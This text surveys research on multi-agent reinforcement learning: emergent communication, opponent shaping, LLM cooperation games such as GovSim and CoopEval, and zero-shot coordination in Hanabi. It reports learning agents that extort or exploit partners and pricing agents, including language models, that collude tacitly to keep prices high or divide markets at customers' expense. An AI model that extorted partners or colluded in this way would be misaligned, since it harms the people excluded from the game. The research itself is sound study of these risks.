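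Agents that learn separately can get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, where the speaker's messages are random and the listener ignores them. In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) tried to get such agents to communicate, without passing gradients between them, by adding one training incentive for speaking and another for listening.

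The speaking incentive builds on the information that a message m carries about the speaker's history x,

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where H(m) measures how varied the messages are overall, and H(m | x) measures how unpredictable they remain once the history is known. The incentive rewards varied messages and steers H(m | x) towards a moderate target, because pushing it all the way to zero led to poor solutions. The listening incentive rewards an agent for choosing its actions with different probabilities than it would have without the messages.

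In one task, a speaker and a listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum. Without communication, the listener can be right only 10% of the time. In the other, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs in each condition and counted the runs that scored better than silent agents could:

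| Added incentive | Adding digits | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening only | 88% | 64% |
| Speaking only | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener did not help. A speaker can earn this reward with messages unrelated to anything it has seen, so the reward does not encourage informative messages.

Eccles and colleagues also checked that the treasure hunters responded to messages. When the researchers fixed the message at the symbol for a particular tunnel, the searching agent in a typical pair reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 normally. But the code was crude, because the finder in that pair reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. If it wasn't, its partner had to search the other three. The incentives made agents start communicating, but often did not lead them to the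 best code.

### When interests diverge

Both of those tasks gave the agents a shared reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had pairs of agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent could see only its own values for the items. They took turns for four to ten rounds, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree, both got nothing. In some versions the agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding once accepted. In others the proposals were hidden, but the agents could exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk.

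Selfish agents did no better with symbols alone, averaging 75% of the maximum combined reward, than with no communication, where they averaged 77%. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol. When they could see each other's proposals, they learned to compromise and split the items fairly. Prosocial agents, which each received the sum of both rewards, reached 99% with symbols. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from the messages. For prosocial pairs, it was right 81% of the time about one agent and 26% about the other, with 20% expected by chance. One agent had learned to report its values while the other chose the split.

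The reward scheme mattered more than the messages. Without communication, sharing the reward raised the prosocial agents' result by 18 percentage points to 95%, and the symbols added only 4 more. Cao and colleagues took their results as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge, and cited Crawford and Sobel's theorem in support. But under that theorem, vague messages can persist when interests conflict only slightly.

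*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) varied the degree of conflict between a sender and a receiver. Each has a target point on a circle. The receiver gets a message from the sender and picks a point, and each agent's loss depends on how far that point is from its own target. The angle between the targets runs from 0°, where the agents share a target, to 180°, where any gain for one is a loss for the other.

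A receiver with no information misses both its own target and the sender's by 90° on average. If the messages let it find its own target exactly, it will go there and miss the sender's target by the full angle between the two. The sender therefore gains from revealing everything only if that angle is below 90°. In the experiments, agents with partly conflicting interests learned to communicate when trained with standard methods. They communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all by 120°.

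A conflict of interest also makes Lowe and colleagues' listening test harder to interpret, because a sender that steers the receiver into a worse choice is still influencing it. *Emergent Communication under Competition* calls this manipulation, and counts an exchange as communication only if both agents benefit. The experimenters could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for cheap talk in the negotiation game. They concluded that communication can emerge in that game only if both agents can benefit, and got selfish agents to communicate after slightly changing the game.

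### Learning to follow a common signal

Agents can also learn to coordinate without sending each other messages. In *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), every agent sees the same random signal z at the start of a game and learns a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s, z) that depends on both the signal and the state s. This is a learned version of the correlated equilibrium at the traffic light. *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021) applies the idea to teams that face an opponent, where a shared signal can help team members coordinate while staying unpredictable to the other side. It reports that team members learn to give a precise meaning to an initially meaningless signal.

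In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018) used common knowledge that agents get from their surroundings. Suppose two robots can see each other, and each knows how far the other can see. Each can then work out which objects they both see, and knows that the other can too. A third robot watching from outside their range has no such common knowledge with them.

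A method called MACKRL arranges policies in a tree. At the top, a rule divides the agents into pairs using only what all of them know in common. Each pair then has a policy that uses the pair's common knowledge and either picks both agents' actions or lets each decide alone. Both members can run this policy separately and get the same answer, so they don't need to exchange messages. The number of ways to pair up agents grows fast, reaching 10,395 for eleven agents, but the method lost little performance when limited to a random selection of pairings.

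Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested MACKRL on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of three, five and eight units. It needed less experience to learn than the leading methods of the time, and its final win rate was similar to the best of theirs. In a simpler game, the researchers controlled how much of the agents' information was common knowledge. When only some information was common knowledge, MACKRL beat both agents that learned independently and agents that used common knowledge alone. A central controller with both agents' observations did better than MACKRL.

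Noisy sensors rule out strict common knowledge, as Halpern and Moses proved, because two agents may disagree about what they both see. Sharing a random number makes them more likely to choose the same action anyway. Suppose robot A picks the left crate with probability 0.60 and robot B with probability 0.55. If each draws its own random number, they pick different crates 49% of the time. If both use the same number between 0 and 1, and each goes left when it is below its own probability, they differ only when it falls between 0.55 and 0.60, or 5% of the time. With this technique, MACKRL's performance declined gradually as the researchers added noise.

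*Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the external signal with one that each agent infers alone. Agents learn to assign the same label to a situation they observe from different places, and each uses the label as an extra input when it acts. The paper calls the label a consensus, but unlike a consensus protocol, the method does not guarantee agreement. An agent with a misleading view may infer a label that differs from its teammates' and not find out.

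### Lost, late and limited messages

Early experiments usually assumed that every message arrived intact and on time. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), most research on imperfect channels has dealt with limited bandwidth, although lost messages are more common in practice. Its method models how a particular channel loses messages, for example under water or in a cave, and uses that model during training to help agents tell damaged messages from intact ones. The method may help less if the agents meet a different pattern of losses once deployed.

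Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, trained agents to send messages that reduce uncertainty about what will happen next. They tested the agents with tight limits on message size and with lossy channels, and report that the agents still performed well when their messages were heavily compressed. Predictive value is a sensible guide to what to send, though a message can improve prediction without helping any agent choose an action.

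*Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* points out that researchers have paid less attention to delay. It describes one method for messages that arrive late by a fixed amount, in which a network with memory combines several old messages into an estimate of the current situation. A fixed delay is easier to handle in theory than a varying one, because an agent that knows the delay can work out when each message was sent.

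### Partners from the same training run

Most agents in these experiments learned alongside the partners they were tested with, and many were hardly separate agents. Agents that share parameters are copies of one network. Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that CommNet's agents could equally be parts of one large controller, and Eccles and colleagues make the same point about any method that passes gradients through the communication channel. Eccles and colleagues' own agents did learn separately, but they spent their whole training with the same partner in the same role.

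These experiments can show that a team can find a code, but not that agents built separately would find the same one. In one of Eccles and colleagues' treasure-hunting pairs, symbol 1 meant a 71% chance that the treasure was in one of the two left-hand tunnels. In another pair trained the same way on the same task, it meant a 46% chance. Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of partners, but the partners still used symbols in largely unrelated ways.

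The response that agents learn to a shared signal is also arbitrary, so two cars trained with different teams could respond differently to the same traffic light and crash.

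## Experiments with self-interested agents that predict each other

Cao and colleagues' negotiating agents did much better when they shared their rewards. Agents with different owners usually can't do that, so researchers have tried to get selfish agents to cooperate by predicting each other. The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play many rounds and can respond to earlier ones.

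### Why independent learners drift to defection

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs for each round:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **First player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player starts from −2, gains 2 if the partner cooperates, and loses 1 by cooperating. In a single round, a player therefore scores 1 more by defecting, whatever the partner does.

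Repetition changes this only if the partner reacts. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability c after the player has cooperated and with probability d after the player has defected. Cooperating now costs 1, and it raises the player's expected payoff in the next round by 2(c − d). If γ is the discount factor, cooperating pays only when

2γ(c − d) > 1

A partner that plays tit for tat has c = 1 and d = 0, so cooperating with it is better than defecting whenever γ is above 1/2. Most partners are less responsive. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so c has to exceed d by at least 0.52 for cooperation to be better. If c and d are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, only about one partner in nine meets this condition.

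A naive learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment and adjusts its own policy to earn more. Against most untrained partners, it learns to cooperate less. An agent that rarely cooperates, whatever happened before, has a small gap between c and d, so its partner has even less reason to cooperate. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff from constant defection.

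### Allowing for the partner's next learning step

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, drops the assumption that the partner is fixed. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected total payoffs. For simplicity, take each θ to be a single number. A naive learner moves θ₁ a small step in whichever direction raises V₁:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁

where δ is the step size. A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will get after the partner has taken a naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the partner's assumed step size. For small steps, that payoff is approximately

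V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The agent can influence Δθ₂, because the partner's best direction depends on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as fixed, gives the LOLA update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)]

The added term multiplies how much a change in the partner's policy would help the agent by how much the agent can alter the partner's incentive to make that change.

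A small case shows why this leads towards tit for tat. Agent 1 cooperates with probability c after agent 2 has cooperated and d after it has defected, while agent 2 simply cooperates with probability q in every round. Without discounting, their average payoffs per round are

V₁ = −2 + 2q − [d + (c − d)q]

V₂ = −2 + 2[d + (c − d)q] − q

Let c, d and q all start at 1/2. A naive agent 1 lowers both c and d, because cooperating reduces its payoff in either case, with a slope of −1/2 for each. A LOLA agent also takes into account that its payoff rises with q at a rate of 2, and that agent 2's incentive to raise q is 2(c − d) − 1. Raising c or lowering d strengthens that incentive, so the added term is +4η for c and −4η for d. If η is above 1/8, the agent raises c and lowers d, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection purely to increase its own payoff. In a one-round game, agent 1 could not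 respond to agent 2's actions, so the added term would be zero and a LOLA agent would learn to defect, as a naive agent does.

Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of learner in the iterated game and measured the average payoff per round:

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive agent** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

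An agent does better by using LOLA, whichever kind of partner it has. Two LOLA agents earn close to −1, the payoff for constant cooperation, and in the 50-run comparison they played tit for tat 81% of the time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retrospective on unexpected results, reports that this surprised the researchers. A LOLA agent takes more than its share from a naive partner, but the naive partner still earns more than it would with another naive learner.

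Foerster and colleagues also tested whether agents would gain from looking further ahead. An agent that accounted for its partner's expected use of LOLA earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 it could have earned by using LOLA itself. The researchers had not ruled out other ways of exploiting LOLA.

### What LOLA has to know

The LOLA update requires the partner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA with and without access to the parameters in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time. When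 they had to estimate the parameters from each other's behaviour, this fell to about 60%, only slightly better than ignoring colour.

Two LOLA agents also misjudge each other, since each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape its partner without being shaped in return. The error resembles that of two level-k reasoners who each underestimate the other by one level. Adding levels does not reliably remove it. In one simple game with large learning steps, the mismatch between what agents assumed and what their partners did grew from 128 with ordinary LOLA to 131,072 with a sixth-order version.

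Willi and colleagues instead trained neural networks to find a pair of update rules in which each rule correctly predicts the other. Their agents learned successfully with a wider range of step sizes and reached a nearly optimal combined payoff in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, though without discovering tit for tat. LOLA also tends to move away from stable solutions that agents have already reached, and researchers had suspected that its mistaken assumptions were the cause. Willi and colleagues proved that agents with correct assumptions can do this too.

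A LOLA agent also looks only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS; Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed this limit by treating each whole game as one move in a longer game. After each game the partner learns, and the agent then picks its policy for the next game, aiming for the highest total reward over the series. The agent does not need to know how the partner learns, because it discovers the results of that learning by trial and error.

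Against naive learners, M-FOS found extortion, a kind of strategy first described by William Press and Freeman Dyson in 2012. For example, suppose an extortioner never cooperates after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates. The partner gets −2 per round if it always defects and −1.57 if it always cooperates, so a learning partner moves towards cooperation. Once the partner always cooperates, the extortioner gets −0.71 per round, which is better than the −1 it would get if both always cooperated. M-FOS agents also learned to exploit LOLA agents.

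Two M-FOS agents trained together learned to cooperate. Lu and colleagues started each agent with naive partners and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents, because training was unstable when the agents learned together from the start. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) later found that agents that took their partners' learning into account came to cooperate in groups that included naive learners, but not in groups without them. Naive partners gave these agents a reason to switch from defection to extortion, and playing each other then moved them from extortion to cooperation.

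### Inferring a partner's strategy during the game

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents could get the same result without being specially designed to predict how a partner learns. They used a sequence model, which is a network that reads the history of a game and predicts what comes next, including both players' actions and the rewards. Such a model can adapt to a partner within one game without changing its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning.

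Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the payoffs were those from Foerster and colleagues' experiment with 2 added to each. An agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a partner with a fixed rule. The rule consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

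To choose an action, the agent used its own sequence model as a simulator. It played out the next 15 rounds many times for each possible action and averaged the rewards to get an estimated value Q̂(a). It then adjusted the probability p(a) that the model gave to each action:

π(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(β · Q̂(a))

The experiment used β = 0.01, so a 5-point advantage in the simulations raised an action's odds by about 5%. The researchers then retrained the model on all the new and earlier games so that it learned to predict the improved behaviour. They repeated this cycle 30 times.

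The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents trained by a standard method that does no simulation also learned to cooperate, so planning ahead was not essential. Varied partners were essential, since agents that trained only with other learners ended in mutual defection. Agents also ended in defection when the researchers told them at the start of each game what rule a fixed partner was following, or that the partner was another learner.

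Weis and colleagues explain these results by building up the behaviour in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed-rule partners, and it learned to work out the partner's rule during a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because an agent that adapts to its partner can be led into cooperating on unfair terms. When they trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within games and then in what they learned between games. An agent that is told whom it faces has no reason to adapt during the game, so its partner loses the chance to influence it.

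The last stage was less reliable with the standard training method, where some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn to cooperate in the same way, since they also learn from varied behaviour and adapt to what they read. However, their evidence comes from small networks in a game with two actions.

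### Working out what a partner will do in reply

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, predict the partner's behaviour rather than its learning. For each action it might take, their agent predicts how the partner will respond. It then estimates how good the result would be for the partner by using its own value function Q with the roles reversed:

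Q_coop = Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(partner's predicted reply, own action)

The agent therefore needs no access to the partner's rewards, but the estimate is sensible only if the partner ranks the outcomes in a similar way. For example, in a single round, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. With α = 1, cooperating scores higher than defecting, by 6 to 4 if the partner cooperates and by 4 to 2 if the partner defects.

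An agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit. Against a standard selfish learner, the agent averaged a payoff of 0.7 per round, while its partner averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore gave the agent a second policy, which replaces the plus sign with a minus and so tries to lower the partner's payoff. The agent keeps a running total of how much the partner's moves have reduced its own payoff compared with what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes the partner for a set number of steps, then returns to cooperating.

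They tested this version with the same standard learner in three games. One was the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 extra and the other player loses 2. The table gives the combined payoffs:

| Game | Two standard learners | Standard learner with a pre-trained switching agent | Standard learner with a switching agent that is still learning | Maximum |
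|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

A single agent that punished and forgave was enough to teach a selfish partner to cooperate. It was less useful in a task where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river and cleaning earns no reward. The combined reward was 14 for two standard learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the version that always cooperates, but results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain. The agents mainly struggled to divide the work, and punishment does little to help with that. The method also covers only two players. In a larger group, an agent would need a way to punish one defector without hurting everybody else.

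Prediction can also help agents that have no reason to cooperate. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) had two agents race to collect food on a grid where walls and a limited field of view often hid the opponent. One version of the learning agent received a map of where the opponent was probably heading. When the food was spread out and visibility was poor, this version collected 0.64 more items per game than an ordinary learner against the opponent it had trained with. When the researchers blanked out the map after training, it collected 0.47 fewer.

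In settings where ordinary training worked well, the advantage almost vanished against an opponent that chased the learner. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that a forager's destination is new information to the learner, whereas a chaser's destination depends on the learner's own movements. Prediction also helped little where food items were close together, because losing one mattered less when another was nearby. In settings where ordinary training often failed, agents with the map did better even after the researchers blanked it out, so part of the benefit came from steadier learning rather than from predicting the opponent during play. Each setting had only three training runs.

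What an agent should predict also depends on the task. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) contrast rock-paper-scissors, where only the opponent's next move matters, with chess, where later positions matter more. Their agents combined several kinds of prediction and learned which ones helped.

### Language models and a shared lake

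*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models' extensive prior knowledge of human behaviour helps them foresee the results of greed, using a simulation called GovSim. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills every month and each agent has 120 tons after a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left.

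Piatti and colleagues ran 15 models in this scenario and two similar ones. Newer models have long since overtaken all 15. Most of them exhausted the resource within a month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full year in 53.3% of runs (8 out of 15). When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a group of four GPT-4o agents, that share fell to 33.3%.

The researchers also removed the monthly conversation for the four models that had survived more than a tenth of the time, and the agents then overused the resource by 22% more. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit that the lake could sustain. Nothing enforced these limits, but agents could see at the end of each month who had broken one.

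Models that were better at working out a sustainable catch from beliefs about what the others would do also kept the resource going longer. Scores on that test accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time, compared with 92% for a test of choosing a sustainable catch alone and 69% for basic questions about the simulation. Stronger models probably did better at everything, so the correlation is limited evidence for the value of prediction. In a more direct test, reminding each agent of what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount extended survival by about four months on average. The models had apparently failed to think through these consequences themselves, but could use them when told.

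### Changing the game for language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. Earlier studies had found that models with stronger reasoning cooperated less, but here recent models nearly always defected in one-round games, whether or not they reasoned first. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time. Defecting always earns a player more points in a single prisoner's dilemma, so the result is little evidence of what models would do with other goals.

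The researchers then changed the rules in four ways:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see how each new partner has behaved. In one version, they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- **A mediator:** each player may let a third party choose for it, according to a plan that everyone can read.
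- **A contract:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might pay each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A mediator can promise to cooperate for both players if both hand over the decision, and to defect for a player who hands it over alone. Handing over the decision then never earns less than defecting independently, and earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also hands over. A contract can instead require anyone who defects to pay the other player 2. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

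Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four arrangements, but universal defection remains one as well. They measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, averaged over four games, where 0% means that everyone defects and 100% that everyone cooperates. They also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored best:

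| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no changes | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Models that saw the longer records cooperated less than those that saw only the partner's own behaviour, although they had better information about the partner. They even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. In 58% of their decisions under the reputation rules, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in their reasoning. Contracts and mediators largely avoid this problem because they make cooperation safe whatever the partner intends, but they need someone to enforce the payments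 or carry out the plan.

Competition between models made cooperation rarer in the unmodified games and more common in games with repetition, mediators or contracts. In the unmodified games, generous models such as GPT-4o lost out to models that exploited them. In the modified games, models whose reasoning identified why cooperation was beneficial received higher payoffs than those that defected.

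### Pricing agents and collusion

The same ability can harm people outside the group. Suppose two shops each earn 6 a week when both charge a high price and 3 when both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns 10 that week. To the shops this is an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which a high price counts as cooperation, but their customers pay for it. If each shop expects the other to answer any price cut with low prices for ever, keeping the price high is worthwhile when

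6/(1 − γ) ≥ 10 + 3γ/(1 − γ)

which holds when γ is at least 4/7. The shops never have to discuss it, because each only needs to predict how the other would react.

Algorithms can reach a collusive outcome without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs competed by repeatedly setting prices, and learned to keep them above the competitive level. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. They had no separate model of the rival, but these estimates can reflect how the rival tends to respond. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), the programs exchanged no messages, and whether high prices lasted depended on timing and on what each program could observe. The same paper describes a later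 experiment in which language models running simulated firms divided several product markets between them, also without communicating.

Collusion is easier to sustain between similar agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which collusion becomes harder when one agent is less patient than the other. In the example of the two shops, a shop with γ = 0.9 would keep its price high. A rival with γ = 0.5 would get a total of 12 by doing the same and 13 by undercutting, so it undercuts even though the patient shop is willing to cooperate.

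*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations which found that, in local markets with two rivals, profit margins rose where both had adopted pricing software but not where only one had. It adds that most research covers markets with two firms, and that both theory and laboratory experiments suggest collusion is harder with more firms.

Whether better prediction leads to cooperation, exploitation or collusion depends largely on how those affected can respond. A naive learner adapts to whatever its partner does, which lets a better predictor extort it. A partner that can also predict and retaliate makes extortion less rewarding, and the two may settle on cooperation if their training has prepared them for it. Customers are not players in the pricing game, so the sellers' agents have no reason to consider customers' losses, however well the agents predict each other.

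This makes it hard to encourage cooperation without also encouraging collusion. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the arrangements they tested could help agents collude at other people's expense. Hiding past prices from competitors might make high prices harder to sustain, but agents sharing a lake rely on similar records of past behaviour to see who has taken too many fish.

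## Experiments that pair agents with unfamiliar partners

Researchers usually test learning agents with the partners they trained with, which is called self-play. Agents can score highly in self-play even if they rely on a convention that outsiders don't share, just as the British and French drivers did well at home and crashed only when they met.

Cross-play exposes such conventions by pairing agents from separate training runs. Let J(A, B) be the average score when an agent from training run A takes the first role and an agent from run B takes the second. The self-play score of run A is J(A, A), and the cross-play score of the two runs is

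½ · [J(A, B) + J(B, A)]

A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores means that the agents depend on habits that partners from other training runs do not share. The runs usually differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the chance events of training.

Researchers commonly pose the problem of unfamiliar partners in two ways. In ad hoc teamwork, which Stone and colleagues set out in 2010, an agent joins teammates that may work in any way and learns about them as it goes, as when a robot joins a group of other robots to play football. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed zero-shot coordination, in which agents meet once and have no time to adapt. Their designers do not know the task in advance and cannot agree on how to play it, but they can agree on a general method of training. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*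 (2025) also limits zero-shot coordination to partners from the same algorithm, while ad hoc teammates may come from different ones.

### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They get a reward only if they both pull the same lever. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

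Agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1. Nothing distinguishes those nine, so two strangers match with probability 1/9 and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that differs from all the others, so two strangers who both look for a choice they can make independently will pull it and get 0.9 every time. It would still be the right choice if its reward were only 0.2, since that is more than 1/9. Self-play would never lead to it, because a pair that trains together can always get a reward of 1 by settling on one of the other nine.

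Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training method. A symmetry is a way of relabelling a task that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the equal levers. Let Φ be the set of all symmetries, and let φ(π₂) be the partner's policy after relabelling φ. Other-Play looks for the joint policy that maximises

J_OP(π) = average over all φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Two agents that always pull lever 3 earn 1 in self-play. But a random relabelling sends the partner to lever 3 only one time in nine, so J_OP is 1/9. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it scores 0.9. In practice, the designer gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every training game. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, provided that the labels have no meaning the agents share. In their experiment, Other-Play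 agents earned 0.9 with strangers, while self-play agents earned 1 in training but failed to coordinate with strangers.

Other-Play doesn't help on the unmarked road, where left and right are symmetrical and there is no third option. It also requires the designer to know the symmetries beforehand. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a set of tasks in which agents cook together in a simulated kitchen, the symmetries change with the kitchen's layout, so no single list covers them all.

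Other-Play can have several incompatible solutions even with a complete list of a game's symmetries. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows this with a two-stage lever game. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers, happen to match, and then choose again. "Both repeat" and "both switch" work equally well, and relabelling the levers changes neither rule. Two runs of Other-Play could therefore learn different rules, so the designers also need a way to break ties.

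### Hanabi before and after Other-Play

Most research on zero-shot coordination uses the card game Hanabi, which *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a test of reasoning about other agents' beliefs and intentions. Players see each other's cards but not their own. They work together to build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint that identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The team loses one of its three lives for each wrongly played card. The score is the number of cards played correctly, up to 25, or 0 if the team loses all its lives.

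Hints are scarce, so good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. If a team has agreed to name a colour only when the card is ready to play, "this card is green" also means "play it". Agents that train together invent their own codes of this kind, so another team's agents may read the same hint as an instruction to discard.

Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play by shuffling the colours, and compared agents from 12 training runs per method with slightly different networks:

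| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| The same, with Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a designer who looked only at those could not tell that one method produced agents that were nearly useless to unfamiliar partners. Other-Play did not remove every private code. Shuffling colours stops agents from giving "red" a secret meaning, but it does not stop them from using a rule such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card", which one agent learned.

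The researchers also asked 20 people from a board-game club to play once with an Other-Play agent and once with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Players kept their points if they ran out of lives. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The test was small, but it suggests that coordinating with people has something in common with coordinating with other programs.

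### Off-belief learning

Other-Play prevents agents from breaking symmetries in arbitrary ways, but it doesn't prevent private conventions that break no symmetry. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) tried to control how much an agent reads into its partner's actions. An agent learns the best policy by assuming that everyone chose their past actions at random and will play well from now on. A random action reveals nothing about what the other player knows, so the agent relies only on what it can observe directly.

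They demonstrate this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each equally likely, and Bob tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, neither of which affects the score. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the team 5 points, or quit, which earns 1. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

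Self-play agents use the light. Half of the runs learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog, so strangers earn 10 or −10 and average about 0. Off-belief learning leads elsewhere:

1. Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so it tells him nothing about the animal.
2. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, and Bob declines for 0.5.
3. Alice, who expects Bob to play well, compares 0.5 for using the light, 1 for quitting, and 10 − 5 = 5 for removing the barrier.

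Alice removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5. If she used the level-k reasoning described earlier, she would quit instead. At the first level, she would expect Bob to act at random in the future as well, so she would see no point in giving up reward to show him the animal.

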